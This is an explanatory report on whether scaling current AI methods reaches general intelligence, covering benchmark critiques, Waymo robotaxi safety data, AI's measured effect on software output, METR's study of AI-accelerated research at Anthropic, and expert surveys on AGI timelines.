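The most common criticism is that the instructions are too clear. In an office, much of the work is finding out what the boss wants and where the figures are. Patwardhan and colleagues accept this and tested the effect by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Patwardhan's team intends to make later versions more interactive. APEX-Agents also tries to be realistic by including cluttered files, but Brand and Burnham can't tell how realistic the clutter is. The test's creators also used language models to make tasks harder, which may have made the tasks less like ordinary work.

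Automatic scoring draws similar complaints. METR needs tasks that a program can mark, which rules out most work that depends on judgement. An AI judge allows a wider choice of tasks but can overestimate newer models. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators put the figure at 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress, but the Center has kept its human evaluators to measure how much work AI can do. APEX-Agents also uses an AI judge, but its checklists consist mostly of facts, which such a judge is less likely to get wrong.

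The tests also involve almost no colleagues or clients. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management, for example, and none of METR's tasks involve cooperating or competing with anyone. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a little closer to real office conditions, with long workflows that cross several applications. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that it has 108 workflows, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In some, the model needs information or permission from a user, and another language model plays that part, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). A simulated user is better than none, but is probably more patient and consistent than a real customer.

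METR examined how much such differences matter by scoring its tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, such as whether the environment changes while the model works. No model in its original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR replies that models improved at a fairly similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. That is a good answer to the claim that progress is confined to tidy work, but it is less convincing about work messier than anything in the test. Second Thoughts reports that the average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

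Witkin's other main objection concerns the human times. METR recruited engineers mostly through its staff's professional contacts and had about three usable times per task. It also paid them by the hour, which he thinks encouraged slow work. But METR paid bonuses for speed too. On a task that took engineers four hours on average, someone earning $50 an hour would have received an extra $200 for finishing first, so working slowly risked losing that money. If all the times were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every model's horizon but leave the growth rate unchanged. Errors that grow with the length of the task are a bigger threat to the trend. The trend could also mislead if models had seen the answers, and Witkin estimates that about a third of the main group of tasks had public solutions.

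The shortage of long tasks is harder to answer. Lee reports that the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. METR could add longer tasks, but one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good engineers can take a month off to do it.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even an AI with near-perfect scores on the three office and freelance tests would be an excellent assistant for separate tasks but not a replacement for whole jobs. People would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do. Mazeika and colleagues claim more for their own test. They think an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have much the same general abilities as people, and could therefore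 take on new jobs as they appeared.

The argument depends mostly on that condition, and a high score couldn't show that a system met it, for the same reason as with ARC-AGI-3. The testers keep 230 of their 240 projects private, but companies can still buy thousands of other ring designs, floor plans and advertisements to train on. To distinguish the resulting system from one that could learn any new trade, researchers would have to put each in a job for several months, change the work in ways its developers hadn't prepared for, and count how often a person had to step in.

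## Systems in use: driving, software and office work

Robotaxis have already faced something like that test, because they have carried passengers on public streets for years while crowds, roadworks and power cuts kept changing the conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the leading service in the United States. Its software only drives, so it isn't AGI in either sense. Within driving, though, it is a good example of a practically close system, because it does nearly the whole job but learned from far more experience than a person needs.

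### How much practice a driver needs

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how its writer had to log 50 supervised hours to get a driving licence in Florida. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, about 180,000 times as far. They have also driven billions of miles in simulation. The 180,000-fold ratio is in the same range as Patel's estimates of how much more text language models need than people.

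The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the mileage depends on how long the cars have been in service as well as how much practice they needed. They were already working without drivers at 7.1 million miles, the distance covered in a 2024 study by Waymo's researchers. That is still nearly 5,000 times the learner's total, and it excludes simulation and all the miles with a safety driver on board. The learner also starts with about 16 years of watching how people and objects move.

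After all this practice, Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do. The company publishes these rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance.

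An outside study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. This figure is also approximate, because the researchers had to estimate which of Waymo's many minor bumps a person would have reported.

The remaining crashes suggest that the cars are worse at fitting in with people than at following the rules. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that braked for a dog in Phoenix and was hit from behind. Another Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The company says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, faster than a person could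 have, but it was drop-off time, and a cautious driver might already have been going slower.

### New cities and unusual days

A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive anywhere in Nashville on the day they move there, whereas Waymo starts with a limited zone and enlarges it. Waymo began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024, and by November 2026 it was in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its Los Angeles zone covers about 210 square miles but excludes the airport, where Waymo needs an agreement with the authorities.

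Waymo's expansion has become much faster. UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* reports that the San Diego service opened to passengers on 1 September, covering about 50 square miles. Waymo was enlarging that zone two months later. San Diego was one of five areas that together gained nearly 250 square miles within about a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). This suggests that each new city takes less work than the early ones did, although a company can also expand faster by spending more.

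The safety figures give better evidence that driving skill carries over to new cities. Waymo's cars have driven 92 million miles in Phoenix and fewer than 9 million in Atlanta, yet their injury rates are fairly close, at 0.56 and 0.81 per million miles. Atlanta is also more dangerous to drive in, with an injury rate for human drivers over three times that of Phoenix. But the Atlanta figure for Waymo comes from only about seven crashes, and the data don't yet include the cities that opened in 2026. Most of Waymo's rides are also still in its older areas. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports roughly 357,000 weekly rides in California in September, when the national total was a little over 500,000.

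When a Waymo car's software can't determine how to proceed, it can send a remote agent a question, such as whether a lane is blocked, and it can reject the agent's advice. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That staffing comes to 11,760 hours a week. The cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 200,000 hours at 20 miles an hour, so Waymo staffed about one hour of remote help per 17 hours of driving. The cars need less help than that because agents spend some of their time waiting for requests. Waymo hadn't disclosed how often its cars request help, Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* noted that month, so it is unclear how much less they need.

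This arrangement works badly when something strange happens to many cars at once. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 left groups of Waymos motionless at intersections, and their requests overwhelmed the remote team, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. If each request takes two minutes, 70 agents can handle 2,100 an hour, but 1,000 cars each sending a request every ten minutes would send 6,000. Most human drivers in the same blackout would work out what to do without help.

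Something similar happened on 4 July 2026, when over 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Robotaxis blocked intersections as the crowd left and delayed some people for more than three hours, according to a New York Times report cited in Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026). At least two robotaxis drove over exploding fireworks. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars repeatedly encountering situations they have no script to handle.

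The Waymo case supports Patel's claim that a company can make up for slow learning with enormous amounts of practice and produce a safer, widely useful system. It also supports the sceptics' claim that such a system will keep needing people for situations it hasn't practised. But it is weak evidence of how much practice a frontier language model would need to learn a new job, since Waymo's software didn't start with a language model's broad knowledge. Driving also suits heavy practice better than most work does, because millions of trips resemble each other.

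### Software at one company

Software is the best place to look for similar evidence about language models, because programmers have used them longer and more heavily than people in most other professions. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a batch of code changes submitted for review before it becomes part of the product.

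He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied records from 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. The 564 who were active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

That raw figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as many pull requests with AI, at the level of use in April 2026. Other ways of estimating the average effect of adoption gave increases from about 14% to 42%, so it is much more certain that AI increased output than by how much.

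The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase in output. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for other firms because the company gave its staff unlimited use of the tools.

Human review didn't keep pace with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The company was moving from using AI for help with tasks towards trusting it with whole tasks. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring,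 but this measure wouldn't reveal code that works now and will be hard to maintain in three years.

### From code to products

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more or better software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing AI users with people who also use AI without the researchers knowing, but other changes between the two years could affect the results.

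They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Some of this gap comes from how the measures work. A developer can produce many more lines by accepting long-winded code, and a release counts the same whether it adds ten features or fixes a typo.

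Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their formula, with equal weights, shows how much this matters:

output = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

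X is the work AI produces and H is the human effort that follows, and both start at 1. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If H stays the same, doubling X raises output by 21%, and even an infinite X raises it by only 26%. In this model, a company that already has plenty of AI-written code gains almost nothing from more of it until people can handle more or AI takes over some of their work.

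The effect is even harder to see among customers. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. More of the new apps also fail to attract even a small audience. They may be bad, or people may be slow to discover them, and the data can't show which. The study also doesn't cover most of the software that companies write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

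### Adoption, profits and revenue

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, 2026). These are the broadest figures on business use, but also the crudest. Firms could only answer yes or no, so a shop that drafts adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a company that has rebuilt its accounts department around agents. The figures therefore can't show how much work AI does.

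*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A real gain can leave profit unchanged, though. If every insurer halves the cost of handling a claim, competition may force them to pass the saving on to customers.

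AI companies' revenue is much more impressive. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 and was near $70 billion by late September 2026, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Customers wouldn't pay this much for something they found useless. But the two figures together are only around 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and neither has been officially confirmed.

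Revenue also measures what customers spend better than it measures what they gain. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, about 20-fold, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. Part of the increase in spending came from developers switching from a rival tool, but the example shows that an AI company's sales can grow far faster than its customers' output. The spending could still be an excellent deal, because $856 a month is small next to a programmer's salary.

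### Why the measured effects are modest

One explanation is that models fail at the parts of jobs nobody prepared them for. Waymo's traffic jams are the clearest example. In software, He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. Old code contains many decisions that nobody wrote down, which a newcomer learns about from colleagues but a model may never see. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not explain the difference.

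Humans are a bottleneck in software partly because the models make serious mistakes. If such mistakes were rare, firms could drop much of the review, and the rate of releases might rise much closer to the rate of coding.

Another explanation is that firms adapt slowly. He and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing over months of use. They compare this with office computers, which brought benefits only after companies had reorganised around them. People evidently did much of the learning on the job, by finding out what the tools were good for. But the models improved during the same months, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of people's learning. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

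Slow adaptation is also unlikely to explain everything. This company had an ambitious target, willing managers and no limits on spending, but the main estimate of its gain was still under 50%, though rising. McKinsey found that large firms are expanding their use of agents, but no more firms than before report an effect on profits. Either explanation fits that finding.

The data may also be behind the technology. Demirer and colleagues point out that most published estimates, typically gains of 15% to 50%, concern early tools such as autocomplete and chatbots. Even the data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, before the strongest current models came out. In the GitHub data, agents that work alone added noticeably to commits but almost nothing to releases. These agents are the newest kind of tool, so the software built with them may not be finished yet. If the delay is the main problem,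 releases and app use should start catching up during 2027, even at firms that don't change how they work.

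## Whether AI systems could find the missing methods themselves

AI companies can use their models on their own research without waiting for customers to adapt, and this may be the use that matters most to the dispute. If a practically close system, one that does most paid work but learns slowly, can do AI research, it might find a way of learning that needs far less data. The gap between the two kinds of AGI would then be temporary.

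For that to happen, several things have to be true:

| Premise | How contested it is |
|---|---|
| A far more data-efficient way of learning exists and can run on computers | Not very. People learn this way, though some of it may depend on how brains are built |
| AI can do most of the work of AI research | Heavily. Models write much of the code, but mostly as assistants |
| Using AI makes the research much faster | Somewhat. The best estimate is a doubling at one company, with wide uncertainty |
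| Faster research produces new ideas as well as quicker improvements to known methods | Heavily. The evidence in favour comes mostly from mathematics |
| Improvements don't get harder to find faster than AI speeds up the search | Heavily, though a single discovery may not need this |

An AI system wouldn't have to be a quick learner itself to find a method for learning quickly. Evolution produced human learning without any intelligence, although it took hundreds of millions of years. But the system might still need the ability it is trying to find, because a research project can last months, and a researcher who can't use failed experiments to improve their judgement may keep choosing bad ones. Notes could preserve the results, but not a good sense of what to try next.

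### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied unreleased models' scores, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the progress of Anthropic's training methods. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

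The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends a good deal on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

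Much of the evidence comes from models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

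METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute could still be driving much of the progress, since the claim is only about why the pace changed. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and other causes account for a fifth of it, or 0.18. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would have been about 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

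*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and training tasks. The economists' analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI.

METR also says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR also warns that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report.

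### What the staff reported

Anthropic's employees claim much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

Earlier studies also suggest treating such answers cautiously. METR (2026) reported in February that the tools of early 2025 had slowed experienced open-source developers, while newer tools sped developers up. By then its randomised trials had become unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study, which probably hid some of the benefit. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised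 the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how far perceived gains can differ from real ones.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer the gain from code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree. Assuming that the new lines were equally good and concise is a large assumption, because AI increased lines of code far more than releases among the GitHub developers that Demirer and colleagues studied.

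### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

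That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders without the evidence most relevant to the dispute. METR had access to figures on improvements in data efficiency. Patel's case would look much weaker if Anthropic's models had begun to need much less data for each new skill, and stronger if they had simply been trained on more tasks. Outsiders can't tell which happened from benchmark scores alone, because the scores could rise at the same rate either way.

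METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that this might soon change. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

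The companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR thought Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

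### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks internal data from other companies suggests a much slower process. In September, OpenAI published how often its models succeed at real research tasks of different lengths, and in November it published a longer series using a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. From these, Naam finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an increase he made to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools.

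He compares these with what METR's public time horizons would imply. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch index. Extending that pattern to current models gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's.

Part of this gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR rates at nine hours could take an OpenAI specialist less than one. Adjusting for this would reduce the gaps to around three- and fourfold, which is still large. The rest could come from the messiness of real research, where a person may know why an earlier experiment failed but the model lacks that information.

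Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend in METR's chart. Slow growth is potentially more damaging to the optimists' case than a low starting point, which fast exponential growth would soon make up for. But researchers may give models harder tasks as they improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. Testing each new model on the same set of private research tasks would provide better evidence.

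A short horizon is also compatible with METR's finding that progress has sped up. Under the simple curve used earlier for time horizons, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes implies a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a 12% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. A researcher who can recognise a good result quickly might hand over an eight-hour task even at those odds, and would also save time on hundreds of shorter ones. The figures are stronger evidence against AI running a whole research programme unattended than against AI helping researchers work faster.

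### Adding more agents

Even if a single AI system is a mediocre researcher, a company can run thousands of copies. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. That is about 880,000 hours in total, or 440 years of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year.

Naam argues that adding agents brings sharply diminishing returns on hard problems. He says the number of agents in the Navier–Stokes run measures effort and doesn't show what the extra agents contributed. In the clearest experiments he knows of with larger teams, each tenfold increase in agents produced at best the same gain as the one before, and sometimes less. He admits that there isn't much data and that the pattern could change.

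One reason to expect AI systems to find the missing methods is that many agents can search at once. If 10,000 agents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding an idea, there would be a 63% chance that at least one found it. But copies of the same model tend to think alike, and if they all overlook the idea for the same reason, running another million may not help.

Naam also reports that OpenAI increased the tokens used per researcher 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments grows as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, since 124^0.1 is about 1.6. Doubling the tokens would then yield about 7% more experiments, and doubling the experiments would take about 1,000 times as many tokens. This estimate is crude, because each experiment may have become more useful and the supply of chips limits how many experiments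 a company can run.

The answer matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research. If twice as many researchers do twice as much research, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last (1.5 / 2 = 0.75). Naam notes that an illustrative model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assumes this kind of return, while in one by Alan Chan and colleagues (2026), doubling research labour multiplies the rate of improvement by 2.6.

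| Effect of doubling the researchers | Months for three successive doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|
| 2.6 times the output | 12, 6.9, 4.0 |
| 2 times the output | 12, 9, 6.8 |
| 1.07 times the output | 12, 16.8, 23.5 |

Progress keeps accelerating in the first two cases and slows down in the last, though the only difference between them is what extra researchers achieve. Naam tentatively estimates that the measured software feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He acknowledges that this could change, and his calculation excludes growth in hardware and investment.

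This is a good argument against assuming an intelligence explosion, but finding a better learning method doesn't require one. If people would find the method in 20 years without AI, and AI makes research 1.6 times as fast, they would find it in 12.5 years even if the loop didn't sustain itself. Naam also claims that parallel agents are good at searching through settings but much less useful for conceptual breakthroughs. That claim is more relevant, because the missing method may well depend on such a breakthrough.

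### What finding a new method would take

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks such breakthroughs could come suddenly. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for over a year before one model began solving them in quick succession. He thinks a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He grants that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but says researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years. The savings that Kim and colleagues got from stronger weight decay, a familiar setting, support this point.

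AI agents are well suited to research on pretraining from little data. An agent can train a network on 200 million tokens, have a program measure the loss on new text, and try again, so it could test thousands of variations. Some of the gains might disappear in larger networks, but human researchers face the same problem.

A method for lasting learning after training would be much harder to search for. The usual loss can't measure it, so researchers would need to score how much practice a system needs to learn an unfamiliar skill, and whether it keeps the skill without losing old ones. If the skill is a trade that people learn over six months, testing each method could take a long time. Shorter tests would give quicker feedback, but agents might find methods that work only on those tests.

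Another difficulty is that the missing method may show its value only in large networks, as in-context learning did. The deciding experiments would then be expensive, and unless the company had the chips to run them, more AI researchers could help only by choosing those experiments better. That would take judgement, because an agent trained to improve results quickly would probably abandon a run like Gwern's catapulting before it could work.

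Commercial incentives could also steer research away from the missing methods. As long as companies can profitably collect more examples of common tasks, they may use their faster research to collect them more cheaply. The strongest reason to look for a new method is the work that training on such examples can't teach a system to do, including whole jobs whose tasks keep changing.

### Whether it would count as scaling

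Suppose that in 2029 an AI system designs a module that lets AI systems gain lasting skills from a few days on the job. On the intermediate reading of scaling, that module would be a new method, even though scaling produced the system that designed it. Sceptics would have been right that current methods lacked something, but scaling those methods would still have been enough to get it, as optimists had claimed.

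This matters more to a company choosing what to fund than to someone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive. The indirect route gives the company a reason to make models better at research even if they remain poor learners. A forecaster who is certain that today's models will never learn like people can still expect AGI in the learning sense soon, if she thinks those models will be good at AI research.

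The method might also come as many small improvements to pretraining and RL rather than one new component. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed falls threefold a year. If the data needed fell as fast, a 50,000-fold gap would take almost ten years to close, or about five at twice the pace. Nobody has shown that data efficiency can improve so steadily for so long, but if it did, the result would count as scaling current methods, whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

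Credit would be harder to assign if people and AI found the method together. If a person supplied the central idea and AI ran the experiments, scaling would have sped up the discovery but would not have been enough to produce it. Judging that case would require knowing whether the AI could have found the idea without a person's guidance.

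## Expert surveys and stated positions

Most AI researchers who have answered the question think current methods lack something needed for general intelligence. The most widely cited figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society that surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. In that survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

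### Who answered and what they meant

AAAI's survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students, so most had probably never worked on a frontier model. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

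"Scaling up" is ambiguous too. A researcher who expected steadily improving versions of pretraining and RL to reach AGI could still have answered "unlikely", because the question seems to be about making today's versions bigger. AAAI interpreted the result more broadly, as a sign of doubt about "current machine learning paradigms".

Some of the doubt came from an older view of AI. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning they apply explicit rules to explicit statements. This looks less likely now that language models have helped find major proofs, but the models also use code and proof checkers, which a respondent could fairly call symbolic.

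AAAI published the results in March 2025, over a year before the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Those two developments would presumably change some answers, but not those of people who had doubted only that larger pretraining runs would be enough.

A smaller poll from October 2026 asked 103 researchers a similar question. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews found that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. These results don't show that scepticism fell from 76% to 52%, because the samples and questions differed. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten points.

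The poll is more useful for showing that people can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed and 43.7% expected it within five years. Even if nobody who said AGI already existed thought AGI needed a breakthrough, at least 18% of all respondents must have expected both a breakthrough and AGI within five years.

### Surveys about dates

The two largest recent surveys asked when AI would reach a given level of ability, not which methods would achieve this. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before AAAI's report came out. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses.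 Staff at frontier companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

The survey asks about two main milestones. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could do the same for any occupation. Since occupations are made of tasks, full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the median date was 2098 for full automation and 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, and Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of parts of a job that a list of tasks leaves out. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier dates get far more publicity, so many readers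 may never learn of the survey's much later ones.

The form of the question also affects the answers. A survey can ask for the year by which something has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a particular year. The two forms should give consistent answers, but Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

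The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests). In April and May 2026, the institute asked whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

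The median expert put the chance of AGI at 80% and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Because the experts' date applies only if AGI happens, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (80% × 50%), though multiplying medians is crude. The experts also gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 if it happens at all, which works out to about 60% overall.

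### How the definitions shape the answers

| Survey | What has to happen | Main answer |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published March 2025 | Scaling current approaches yields AGI | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
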